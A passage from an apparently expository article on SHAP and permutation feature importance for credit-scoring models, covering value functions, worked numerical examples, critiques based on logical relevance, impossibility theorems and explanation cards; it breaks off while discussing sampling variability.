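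Cickovic and Serafino conclude that the methods obscure what drives a model's behaviour. Their comparison can't establish this, because it compares the scores with the equation that generated the data rather than with what each fitted model computes. Suppose the equation were Model C and training produced Model A. A correct explanation of Model A would give x2 no importance, and the simulation would count this as a mistake. Low agreement between the scores and the equation could come from a bad explanation, or from a good explanation of a model that relies on the features differently than the equation does, as equally accurate models can.

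A better check would be easy for the linear regression, because its fitted coefficients are available to read. If the features are on the same scale, plain shuffling ranks them by the size of those coefficients, apart from sampling noise, however correlated they are. A wrong ranking would then mean that the regression itself had estimated the coefficients badly.

The simulation is good evidence for a narrower claim, that a single fitted model's feature ranking can be a poor guide to what drives the outcome. This matters to a bank that wants to know why borrowers default.

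### Grouping correlated features

Cickovic and Serafino suggest reporting importance for groups of related features, such as credit behaviour or socioeconomic status. One way is to keep the model and shuffle all of a group's columns together, so that each borrower gets another borrower's whole set of values. This keeps loan amount and repayment consistent with each other, and it prevents the model from getting the shuffled information from an unshuffled near-duplicate in the group. To check scores that correlation has lowered, Hooker and colleagues consider it most reliable to remove or shuffle pairs of features together and then retrain the model. The separate scores aren't enough to calculate the joint one.

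scikit-learn's tumour example takes another route. It clusters the features by correlation, keeps one from each cluster and trains a new forest, which is still 97% accurate. This is a sensible way to simplify a model before using it. It doesn't explain decisions that the original model has already made, and the number of clusters depends on a threshold that the analyst picks by eye.

Grouping works best when the features form tight, separate clusters. When there are many weak correlations across the dataset, as in the Bank staff's simulation, any grouping separates some related features, so shuffling one group still breaks its correlations with the others. Clustering by pairwise correlation can also miss relationships among three features. For example, a £10,000 loan over one year and a £50,000 loan over five years both cost about £833 a month before interest. The monthly repayment may therefore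 correlate only moderately with loan amount and with loan length, even though the two together almost determine it. Cickovic and Serafino warn that with many correlated features, defining meaningful groups can become a research task of its own.

A group score also doesn't show which feature the model used. Models A and B both score 2 when x1 and x2 are permuted together, so an applicant who disputes the tax-return income can't learn from the group score whether correcting it would make any difference.

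## SHAP and the choice of what replaces a missing feature

SHAP divides the difference between one prediction and a reference value among the features. The calculation depends on what the model would output if it had only some of an applicant's features. There are several reasonable ways to define that output, and they can lead to different explanations for the same refusal.

### The Shapley formula

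The formula comes from a 1953 paper by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley about games in which players earn money together. Let v(S) be the amount that a group S would earn without the others. The players join one at a time in random order, and each gets the average increase in earnings at the moment of joining. With n players, player i receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

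where the sum covers every group S that excludes i, and |S| is the size of the group. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of S join before i. With two players there are only two orderings, so

φ₁ = ½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

where ∅ is the empty group. The appendix to *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) lists four properties that only this formula satisfies:

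- Efficiency: the payments add up to the total.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get the same payment.
- Dummy: a player who never adds anything gets nothing.
- Linearity: if two games are added together, so are each player's payments.

The proof starts from simple games in which one team earns 1 if all its members are present and nothing otherwise. Dummy, symmetry and efficiency together require the team's members to share the 1 equally. As *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) explains, every other game is a combination of these simple ones, so linearity determines the split in those games too.

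Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, used a slightly different list of properties and claimed that symmetry followed from the others. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) and *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) give counterexamples. One is to add the players in a single fixed order, which satisfies the other properties but can give all the credit to one of three equally important players.

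In SHAP, the players are the features and the total is the prediction minus the reference value. But a credit model normally needs every feature to make a prediction, so it has no v(S) for an incomplete application. Someone must choose a rule for v, the value function, before the properties can determine the SHAP scores. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the many possible choices make the uniqueness result "meaningless" as an argument for any particular SHAP score.

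### Three value functions

Suppose that f is the model, x is the applicant's record and S is the set of known features. The main choices are:

- Single-baseline: take the missing values from one reference record r, so v(S) = f(x_S, r_rest).
- Interventional: take them from each record in the background data in turn and average the outputs, so v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].
- Conditional: average the model's output over people who share the applicant's known values, so v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

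If the loan amount is known to be £1,000 and the monthly repayment is missing, interventional SHAP will sometimes fill in a £2,200 repayment from a mortgage. Conditional SHAP uses only repayments that occur with £1,000 loans. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree only when the features are independent.

### The scores for Models A, B and C

Of the three credit models described earlier, A outputs x1, B outputs x2 and C outputs their average. Both features have mean 0, and the applicant has x1 = x2 = −1. For all three models, v(∅) = 0 and v({1, 2}) = −1, which leaves only v({1}) and v({2}) to calculate.

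Start with interventional SHAP for Model A. If only x1 is known, the output is −1. If only x2 is known, the model gets other people's values of x1, which average 0. The scores are therefore

- x1: ½(−1 − 0) + ½(−1 − 0) = −1
- x2: ½(0 − 0) + ½(−1 − (−1)) = 0.

Model B gives the same numbers, swapped between the two features. For Model C, when only one feature is known, it contributes half of −1 and the missing one averages 0, so v is −0.5 whichever feature is known. Each feature gets ½(−0.5 − 0) + ½(−1 − (−0.5)) = −0.5. For any linear model, the interventional score is the feature's coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its average.

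Conditional SHAP also needs the correlation. Let it be 0.8, with both features following a joint bell curve. People with x2 = −1 then have an average x1 of −0.8, so Model A's average output for them is −0.8:

- x1: ½(−1 − 0) + ½(−1 − (−0.8)) = −0.6
- x2: ½(−0.8 − 0) + ½(−1 − (−1)) = −0.4.

For Model C, v is −0.9 whichever feature is known, and the scores are again equal.

| Model | Interventional scores (x1, x2) | Conditional scores (x1, x2) |
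|---|---|---|
| A | (−1, 0) | (−0.6, −0.4) |
| B | (0, −1) | (−0.4, −0.6) |
| C | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, −0.5) |

Conditional SHAP gives x2 40% of the total for Model A, although Model A never uses x2. This is consistent with the dummy property, which applies to the game v rather than to the model. Knowing x2 helps to predict Model A's output, so x2 is not a dummy in v. As the correlation approaches 1, the conditional scores for all three models approach (−0.5, −0.5), so they no longer show which of the two figures the applicant would need to correct.

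### Versions for trees

TreeSHAP is a fast way to calculate SHAP scores for decision trees and forests. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) notes that TreeSHAP offers two methods, and that recent releases use the interventional one by default. The other, the path-dependent method, needs no background data. It follows the applicant's branch when a tree splits on a known feature, but when the feature is missing, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training records that went each way.

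The path-dependent method only partly accounts for correlations between features, although researchers often class it as conditional. If no tree splits on x2, x2 gets a score of zero however strongly it correlates with x1. When a tree uses both features, the scores can depend on the order of the splits.

Suppose a tree outputs 1 if an applicant's income is high on both the tax return and the bank statement, and 0 otherwise. Half of all applicants have a high income on each document, and 90% of those with a high income on one also have it on the other. For an applicant with both, interventional and conditional SHAP each give the two documents 0.275. If the tree splits on the tax return first, the path-dependent values are:

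- nothing known: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45
- only the tax return known: 0.9
- only the bank statement known: 0.5
- both known: 1.

The value of 0.5 does not account for how a high income on the bank statement makes a high income on the tax return likely. The tax return gets a score of ½(0.9 − 0.45) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.475, and the bank statement gets 0.075. A tree that splits on the bank statement first would swap these scores, even though it makes the same prediction for everyone.

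### The dispute over the right version

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages, but their general-purpose software approximated them with interventional averages, assuming that features were independent. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that interventional averages were the right choice and that better estimates of the conditional averages would make SHAP worse.

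They distinguish a person's actual income from the number entered into the model. The entries cause the output, and changing one entry leaves the others as they were, so the effect of setting some entries is exactly the interventional average. Explaining the program therefore doesn't require a theory of how income and debt affect each other.

Janzing and colleagues also tested both versions on linear models, using simulated data and measurements from smartphones. They defined the correct answer as the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, which is the interventional score for a linear model. The interventional scores were much closer to this standard than the conditional scores were. The test therefore shows how far conditional scores can differ from the standard, but gives no independent reason to adopt it.

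Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of ten measurements, and conditional SHAP gave non-zero scores to all seven unused ones. If a patient's value on every measurement is unique in the data, any single measurement identifies the patient, so conditional averages taken directly from the data give all ten measurements the same score. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data is enough to cause this. Averaging over similar patients instead of identical ones avoids the problem, but the scores then depend on how similar the patients have to be.

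Conditional scores can also move in the wrong direction. In another of their examples, the model is 100x + y and the data contains three equally common records: (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising y from 0 to 1 while x = 1 raises the output from 100 to 101, but y's score falls from about 16 to about −8. The score falls because the records with y = 1 include the only one with x = 0, which lowers their average output.

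Chen and colleagues think the right version depends on the purpose. In a second part of their leukaemia experiment, they replaced the model with one that spreads its weight across each group of correlated genes. Even interventional scores then spread the credit among those genes. A researcher who wants to learn about the data can therefore change the model instead of the value function.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues object to both versions in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020). Like shuffling, interventional SHAP tests the model on records that never occur. In their example, a model has three features, and the third is the product of the other two. Filling in the third independently almost always produces an impossible record, but the model's prediction for that record still affects the score.

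Their main objection to conditional SHAP is that its scores depend on which features are included. If we add an exact copy of x2 to Model A's inputs, with the correlation still at 0.8, there are three features and x1 comes first in a third of the orderings. It contributes −1 in those and −0.2 in the rest, so its score shrinks from −0.6 to about −0.47. The two features that the model ignores now get more than half of the total, although the model hasn't changed.

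Kumar and colleagues also question linearity, which they consider natural for models that add up separate effects but not for others. If a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output, even if one feature's value is very large and another's is very small.

*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) attempts a compromise. Its value function multiplies the model's output by how common the record is, so predictions for impossible records hardly count. But the properties it lists show that the scores then add up to a difference in that product instead of a difference in the prediction, which would be hard to explain to an applicant.

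Gnasso prefers conditional scores for finding which features carry information about a prediction. For a refusal letter, the case for interventional SHAP is stronger. If Model A refused the applicant, listing x2 as a reason would be wrong. The lender still has to check that the score doesn't depend on predictions for impossible loans.

### When the model uses a proxy for a protected trait

Suppose x2 records a protected trait, such as ethnicity, and x1 is a feature of the applicant's neighbourhood that correlates with it. Model A uses only the neighbourhood. Interventional SHAP gives the trait a score of zero and the neighbourhood −1. These scores describe the formula correctly, but an auditor would have to recognise the neighbourhood as a proxy for the trait. Conditional SHAP gives the trait −0.4, which draws attention to its connection with the neighbourhood.

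Chen and colleagues demonstrated this with health records from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. When they added body mass index to the features to explain, conditional SHAP still gave it some of the credit. They suggest using this to detect hidden reliance on a sensitive feature, but acknowledge that a simple correlation analysis could also find the proxy.

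A conditional score can't show whether the reliance is improper. If x1 were the applicant's record of missed payments and had the same correlation with ethnicity, the scores would be identical. The trait also has to be among the features being scored, so a lender that doesn't collect data on ethnicity can't calculate a conditional score for it.

A score of zero does not prove fairness under either version. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) gives an example in which x1 is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, and the protected trait is its square, either 1 or 4. If the model outputs x1, both versions give the trait a score of zero for every applicant, because the average output is zero in both groups. But if the bank lends to anyone with an output above 1.5, it will approve half of the applicants in group 4 and nobody in group 1. Comparing approval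 rates would reveal this difference.

Ferrara proposes training a second model to guess the trait from all the other features' SHAP scores together. In tests with linear models on US census data, this worked almost equally well with interventional and conditional scores, probably because both are simple recombinations of the same features when the model is linear.

### The comparison group

Interventional SHAP's explanations also depend on whose records are in the background data. Suppose a lender gives applicants 1 point for each £1,000 of income and each year at their current address, subtracts 5 points for each missed payment, and lends to people with at least 45 points. The table shows the explanations of one refused applicant's score with two different groups as the background data.

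| | Applicant | Average of all applicants | Score against all applicants | Average of approved applicants | Score against approved applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £40,000 | £35,000 | +5 | £50,000 | −10 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 1 | −5 | 0.6 | −7 |
| Years at address | 4 | 5 | −1 | 8 | −4 |
| Total points | 34 | 35 | −1 | 55 | −21 |

The main reason for the low score is missed payments when this applicant is compared with all applicants, but income when the comparison is with approved applicants. The comparison with all applicants explains the refusal poorly because it accounts for a gap of one point between this applicant and an average applicant, whom the lender would also refuse. The comparison with approved applicants accounts for the gap that matters to someone who wants to know why others got a loan.

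Kumar and colleagues raise a related problem with the usual reference value, the average prediction. People normally ask why one thing happened instead of another, but there may be no realistic applicant whose score equals the average, so nobody would have expected that score.

Sundararajan and Najmi suggest choosing a reference record for the person who will read the explanation. For a refused applicant, the reference could have the same age as the applicant, so that age scores zero and the explanation covers only things the applicant can change. This would be a bad choice for an auditor, because age would score zero even if the model penalised older people heavily. In their checklist, Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report the assumptions behind an attribution, and a lender could do the same by naming the comparison group in its letter.

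### Grouping ages and merging categories

How a feature is encoded can also change its score. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) used gradient-boosted trees and US census data from Virginia to predict whether 46,144 people earned more than $50,000 and whether 25,524 people had public health insurance. They tested two kinds of encoding change.

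First, they grouped ages into ranges and trained a new model on the grouped data. Age generally became less important as the ranges got wider. For some people, its rank changed by as many as 20 places, in a list that counted each category of a feature such as race separately. Where age had been the most important feature, it often dropped by three to five places. These results don't show that SHAP was wrong, because a model given only age ranges has less information about age to use.

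In the second test, which is more worrying for auditors, Hwang and colleagues kept the original model and changed only the data they gave to SHAP. For one person, replacing exact ages with the median of one of 12 age ranges moved age from first to fifth place in the importance ranking. Grouping can have this effect because it can move an unusual age closer to the average. If a 30-year-old is in a range with a median of 38 and the average age is 44, the distance from the average shrinks from 14 years to 6. In a linear model, age's SHAP score would shrink in the same proportion.

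They then used an optimisation procedure to find age ranges that made age look as unimportant as possible. They also merged racial categories. On the insurance data, putting White and Black people in one category brought the importance of race close to zero.

The only check on these explanations was whether the scores still added up to the original yes-or-no prediction. They did for at least 98% of people when race was merged, and for about 89% to 97% when ages were grouped, depending on the dataset and the number of groups. This check is weak because an explanation can pass it while giving most of the credit to the wrong features. In effect, the scores describe how the model treats people whose ages or races have been altered. An auditor can avoid this problem by running SHAP on the exact inputs the model used for its decisions.

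### Causal versions

Causal versions of SHAP try to account for how features affect one another in the world. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) defines v(S) as the average prediction after setting the known features to the applicant's values and letting the other features change as a result. If a pay cut causes missed payments, the pay cut's score includes both its direct effect on the prediction and its indirect effect through the missed payments.

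For Model A, the result depends on why x1 and x2 are correlated. If x2 causes x1, setting x2 to −1 lowers the average x1 to −0.8, and the scores are (−0.6, −0.4), the same as for conditional SHAP. If x1 causes x2, or if something else causes both, setting x2 doesn't change x1, and the scores are (−1, 0). The tax return and the bank statement both reflect the applicant's pay, so (−1, 0) would be correct for them. All three causal relationships can produce the same correlation, so we can't tell which scores are right from data on x1 and x2 alone.

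Asymmetric Shapley values need only partial knowledge of causes. They drop the symmetry property and use only orderings in which causes come before their effects. With conditional averages and x2 as the cause, Model A's scores become −0.2 for x1 and −0.8 for x2. If x1 is the cause, they are −1 for x1 and 0 for x2. Kumar and colleagues consider this sensitivity to prior assumptions a serious limitation.

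*cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that some causal knowledge is necessary when the aim is to learn about the world. In its example, eating a lot of carbohydrates can explain a high blood glucose reading, so among people with the same high reading, those who ate more carbohydrates may be less likely to have an illness that raises glucose. A score based only on these associations could make carbohydrates look protective. *cc-Shapley* avoids this by measuring a feature's importance after setting the other features by intervention instead of just observing them. This requires knowing which features are causes of the outcome and which are effects.

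## What exact attributions cannot reveal about a decision

Suppose a lender has chosen a value function and a comparison group, and can calculate every SHAP score exactly. An applicant might infer from the scores that a feature with a score of zero played no part in the refusal, or that raising a feature with a negative score would help. Several proofs show that such inferences can be wrong even when the scores are exact. It is harder to establish how often they are wrong for ordinary models.

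### A score of zero for the only feature that matters

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two features, each either 0 or 1. The model outputs 1 whenever x1 = 1, so x2 makes a difference only when x1 = 0:

| | x2 = 0 | x2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| x1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |

Take a case where both features are 1, so the output is 1. Changing x2 alone does nothing, while changing x1 alone raises the output to 1.5. If all four combinations are equally common, the value function gives:

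- nothing known: (−0.5 + 1.5 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75
- only x1 known: 1
- only x2 known: (1.5 + 1)/2 = 1.25
- both known: 1.

The SHAP scores are therefore

- x1: ½(1 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1.25) = 0
- x2: ½(1.25 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25.

The score for x1 is zero because two contributions cancel. Learning that x1 = 1 raises the expected output by 0.25 when x2 is unknown and lowers it by 0.25 when x2 is known. All of x2's score comes from the case where x1 is unknown, although the model always receives x1 when it produces an output. Switching between interventional and conditional SHAP wouldn't change these scores, because the two features are independent here.

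The problem also arises without this model's sudden jumps. Létoffé and colleagues describe a continuous model, whose output can't change faster than a fixed rate, in which x1 again scores 0 and x2 scores 0.5.

### Logical relevance and the corrected scores

This objection relies on a definition of relevance from logic. A set of features is sufficient for a decision if fixing them at the applicant's values guarantees that decision, whatever values the other features take. A feature is logically relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, one that contains no smaller sufficient set. In the example above, x1 is sufficient by itself, so x2 is irrelevant to this output, though not to the model as a whole.

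*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) uses a three-feature example that translates easily into lending. Suppose a lender approves employed applicants if they have a clean payment record, and unemployed applicants if they have savings. It refuses an employed applicant who has savings but has missed payments. Employment and the missed payments together guarantee the refusal, but neither does alone. Savings are irrelevant to this refusal because the lender considers them only for unemployed applicants.

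If approval counts as 1, refusal as 0 and all eight combinations are equally common, the exact SHAP scores are −0.25 for employment, −0.375 for the payment record and +0.125 for savings. The applicant could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the savings had counted in their favour.

Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping the Shapley formula but changing the value function, so that v(S) is 1 if the features in S are sufficient for the output and 0 otherwise. In the first example, x1 scores 1 and x2 scores 0. In the lending example, employment and the payment record get ½ each and savings get 0. With this change, a feature scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant. When the output is a number, someone also has to decide how small a change must be to count as no change.

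The corrected scores lack some of what people want from SHAP. They have no sign, so the ½ for employment doesn't show whether having a job helped or hurt. They also always add up to 1, so they can't show how many points each feature contributes to the gap between a refused applicant and a typical approved one.

Sufficiency is also hard to check, because it depends on every possible combination of the other features. For complex models, the group's program, nuSHAP, searches only a sample of records for counterexamples. If that sample is the training data and nobody else in it has exactly the applicant's income, nuSHAP treats income alone as sufficient. If all the applicant's values are unique, every feature gets the same score. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem with conditional averages taken directly from data.

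### Is relevance a fair test, and how often does SHAP fail it?

SHAP measures average contribution and is not defined in terms of sufficiency. The +0.125 for savings correctly measures how much learning about this applicant's savings raises the expected output, averaged over the orders in which someone might learn the three facts. It doesn't violate the dummy property either, since savings do affect decisions about unemployed people.

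The objection has more force against the way researchers have described the scores. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, quote an earlier paper's claim that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero. An applicant would take "the prediction" to mean their own, but the dummy property doesn't guarantee a zero for a feature that had no influence on that one prediction. *The Explanation Game* (2025) concludes that people should give up the existing scores wherever rigour is paramount. That follows if they need to know which facts settled a decision, but not if they want an average contribution and understand it as one.

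For larger models, *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that in some classifiers an irrelevant feature has the largest score. The proof doesn't show how common this is. To estimate that, Marques-Silva and Huang checked the scores for all 16 possible inputs to each of the 65,534 non-constant yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no features, a total of 1,048,544 decisions.

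| Mismatch between score and relevance | Functions with at least one case | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.7% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature ranks first | 1.9% | 0.16% |

The paper emphasises the percentage of functions affected, which is much higher than the share of decisions affected because a function counts if even one of its 16 cases is bad. The share of decisions is closer to the risk an applicant faces. By that measure, irrelevant features routinely get small scores but rarely rank first.

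These rates may not hold for trained models. Most of the 65,534 functions are arbitrary patterns that no lender would use, and real models have more features, which take many more values.

Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP's rankings with the corrected ones on 11 datasets, using logistic regression, trees, nearest-neighbour models and neural networks. Their measure of overlap runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few features. It averaged 0.84 for iris flowers, between 0.3 and 0.4 for census data and 0.00 for images of handwritten digits. They describe this as "essentially no correlation", which is too strong for the iris result, although some overlap is likely by chance with only four features to rank. Low overlap shows that the two scores measure different things in practice, but not which is more useful.

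### Predicting the effect of a small change

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for flexible models, using a feature's score to predict how changing that feature would affect the output can be no better than guessing. People make this kind of prediction when they see a positive score for income and expect a slightly higher income to raise the output further.

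Inferring a model's behaviour from attribution scores can be treated as a statistical test. A user who sees only the scores must choose between two hypotheses about the model near one applicant, for example that a small rise in income would raise the output, or that it would lower it. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting the first hypothesis when the second is true. Each is calculated for whichever model consistent with the true hypothesis makes that probability lowest.

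Someone who flips a coin gets 0.5 for both, and someone who always keeps the first hypothesis gets 1 and 0. Guessing therefore always produces a sum of 1. The theorem is that no rule for reading the score can do better:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

It applies to attributions that are complete and linear. An attribution is complete if its scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, a property also called efficiency. It is linear here if, when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Interventional SHAP satisfies both conditions. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a reference record to the actual one. Conditional SHAP isn't linear in this sense, because it can credit a feature that the model ignores.

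The result also requires at least one background record whose value for the feature lies outside the small range in question. The model must come from a class flexible enough to behave in any chosen way within that range and differently outside it. Neural networks of ordinary size meet this condition. The scores do reveal the effect of a change for linear models, which are not flexible enough.

Two models can give a feature the same score even if they respond to changes in it in opposite ways. Suppose both models use only income and output 0.5 for an applicant who earns £40,000. Between £35,000 and £45,000, the output rises with income in one model and falls in the other. Completeness requires income's score to equal 0.5 minus the average output, which depends mostly on people who earn far more or far less. Adjusting the outputs for those people can bring the average to 0.3 in both models,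 so income scores +0.2 in both. Different adjustments could produce any other score without changing the slope at £40,000. The gradient would distinguish the two models, at least for very small changes in income.

Like the existence proofs about relevance, this is a worst-case result, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated an average over simple curves of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. By their calculation, the score and the slope at x = 1 have opposite signs for between 25% and 50% of the curves. For n = 2, the share is about 31% when the background values of x average 0 and their squares average 0.75. But the share depends heavily on the background data. If every background record had x = 0.8, the signs would disagree for only about 2% of the curves.

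### The experiments on eight datasets

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular (wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and the age of shellfish) and three of images. They examined 20 cases per network, moving one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. The two tasks were to tell whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

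SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered inputs, did much better on some tabular tasks, but on images every method was close to random guessing.

The poor result on the first task comes partly from how the test uses the scores. A high score counts as evidence that raising the feature would raise the output. But SHAP gives a below-average income a negative score even when more income always raises the output, so the test would be wrong about half the time for a linear model. For such a model, dividing the score by the difference between the feature's value and its average would give the right answer every time.

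This may also explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the reference than with its average. No value is below the minimum, so the sign problem disappears. The experiment is still a fair test of a common practice, since researchers do use the signs this way, but it is weaker evidence that the scores contain no usable information. The theorem doesn't have this weakness, because it covers every way of converting the score into an answer.

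### Running the model again

Anyone with access to the model can answer these questions without an attribution, by changing the feature and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs it takes to detect whether a feature matters locally. Suppose the output can't change faster than a rate L, and the user wants to detect a change of at least ε when the feature moves by up to δ. With n runs at random values, the test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with probability at least

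1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give a 92% probability of detection. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may move together. For ten features, such as ten pixels that might contain a watermark, a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. That is feasible for most lending models, but larger groups soon require an impractical number.

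To tell an applicant whether £1,000 more income would have changed the decision, a lender should therefore rerun the model with the higher income. The applicant usually can't do this and has to rely on whatever the lender chooses to report.

### What an explanation rules out

The theorem about small changes concerns one feature near one applicant. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) examines more generally whether the recipient of an explanation can learn anything from it about the model's other predictions.

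The analysis begins with all the models that the recipient considers possible, such as all decision trees. The prediction for one applicant rules out the trees that would have given a different prediction, and the explanation then rules out those that would have produced a different explanation. For a random sample of other people, the explanation is informative if, with positive probability, it excludes at least one pattern of predictions that was possible before the explanation was given. It is uninformative if every such pattern remains possible, however large the sample.

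An attribution can rule out some models and still fail to meet this standard. A decision tree's output is constant between its cuts, so its gradient is almost always zero. A zero gradient rules out trees with a cut exactly at the applicant's values, but trees with slightly different cuts can make the same predictions on any finite sample.

For trees of unlimited depth, exact interventional SHAP scores are uninformative too. Apart from the overall average, the scores depend only on the model's output for records that exactly match the applicant on at least one feature. If the features are continuous, nobody in a random sample has such a match. A deep enough tree can therefore put each person in the sample in a tiny leaf of their own and give them any prediction without changing the applicant's scores, as long as small adjustments elsewhere keep the average the same.

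The explanation can be informative if the tree's depth is limited. A tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ leaves, so a tree of depth 3 can output at most eight different values. A large enough sample with varied predictions uses all the leaves, leaving none free to adjust the SHAP scores. The scores then rule out some patterns of predictions.

Günther and colleagues prove that when decision trees can be arbitrarily deep, any finite number of explanations is as uninformative as one, because a deep tree can match each explanation by changing its output on a tiny part of the data.

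The result also holds for additive models, which are usually SHAP's best case. If a model adds up a separate function of each feature, interventional SHAP recovers each function's exact contribution relative to its average. But if those functions can change arbitrarily between nearby values, income's contribution at £40,001 can't be inferred from its contribution at £40,000. Faithful scores for one person are then useless for predicting what the model does with anyone else.

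In this result, "uninformative" means that the recipient can't exclude anything with certainty. Someone who thinks wildly jagged models are unlikely could still learn something from the scores, but the paper leaves arguments based on probability to future work. Scores that count as "informative" may also reveal very little. For example, a boosted model with 100 trees of depth 3 can be rewritten as a single tree of depth 300, so its depth is bounded, but the argument about leaves would then need a sample of about 2³⁰⁰ people.

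Günther and colleagues accept post-hoc explanations as heuristics for exploring data or debugging code, where an occasional wrong conclusion may do little harm, but not where people need to rely on them.

Counterfactual explanations have a similar limitation. If a lender guarantees that a counterfactual is the nearest record with a different decision, the applicant learns that every closer record would also be refused. In practice, software searches for a nearby record without guaranteeing that it is the nearest. If the model can be arbitrarily complex, such a counterfactual reveals only the decision for that record, not the decisions for the records around it.

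### Explanation cards

If an explanation is uninformative because the model's output might change sharply with small changes to the input, the provider can measure how sharply it changes for inputs close to the applicant's and report the result. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching this information to each explanation, along with plain instructions on which conclusions are valid.

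Their lending example uses a decision tree trained on German credit data. The card's advice to a refused applicant is to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, this will work as long as the savings stay above that amount and the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Changes in housing or other loans make no difference, but a change in job or number of dependants might. The provider can read these limits directly from the tree, because everyone in the same leaf gets the same decision.

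For SHAP, the guarantee is a region around the applicant in which each score stays within a stated tolerance. Since the scores add up to the prediction minus a fixed average, the prediction can't move by more than the sum of the tolerances. If the predicted chance of repayment is 0.7 and the tolerances add up to 0.1, everyone in the region has a prediction between 0.6 and 0.8. The recipient can then rule out a prediction of 0.2 for any applicant in the region, which the scores alone wouldn't allow. Günther and colleagues prove that such an explanation is informative, even for trees of unlimited depth, if the tolerances are small enough and the region contains a positive share of the population.

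Stable scores can still mislead someone who wants to know the effect of a change. In a heart disease model built from 100 boosted trees, the SHAP scores for age rose with age among one patient's 50 nearest neighbours, but raising that patient's age in the model lowered the predicted risk. A doctor looking at a plot of the age scores would naturally conclude the opposite. Changing age can also change the scores of all the other features, which the plot for age doesn't show.

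The card therefore adds two dotted lines showing the largest and smallest changes in prediction when the provider varies age for each of the neighbours. The doctor can use the plot as a rough guide to the effect of age if the lines are close together, but the card warns against this if they are far apart, as they were for this patient. The provider gets these lines by running the model on altered records, so this part of the card shows the results of querying the model directly, alongside the SHAP scores.

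The SHAP card is less well supported than the decision tree card. The theorem requires the scores to stay within their tolerances everywhere in the region, but the published example calculates them only for the 50 neighbours. In a forest of deep trees, an applicant who falls between those neighbours could have quite different scores. Nobody has yet tested the cards in a user study, so it is also unclear whether doctors or applicants would understand them.

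## Different explanations from rerunning or changing the explanation method

Exact SHAP scores are the same every time, but for many models the software can only estimate them, and the estimates depend partly on chance. A lender that reruns the software on the same model and applicant may therefore get different top reasons. Switching from SHAP to another method can also change the reasons, usually because the other method measures something different.

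### Where chance enters

SHAP needs the model's output for every subset of known features. There are 2ᵈ subsets of d features, which is 1,024 for 10 features and about a million for 20. Interventional SHAP runs the model once for every combination of subset and background record, so explaining one applicant's score with 20 features and 100 background records would take about 100 million runs.

Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version, runs the model on only a sample of the subsets. It then fits a weighted linear regression that uses which features are known to predict the model's output, and the coefficients are the scores. Permutation SHAP instead averages over a sample of the possible orderings of the features. Users of either version usually draw the background records at random from the training data, so chance affects both the background and the choice of subsets or orderings.

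For a linear model, only the choice of background records makes scores vary between runs, because each score is the coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its background average. The average of 100 random records has a standard error of a tenth of the feature's standard deviation. Under Model A, which outputs x1, an applicant with x1 = −1 has an exact score of −1, but about a third of runs with 100 records would give a score below −1.1 or above −0.9. Halving the standard error takes four times as many records.

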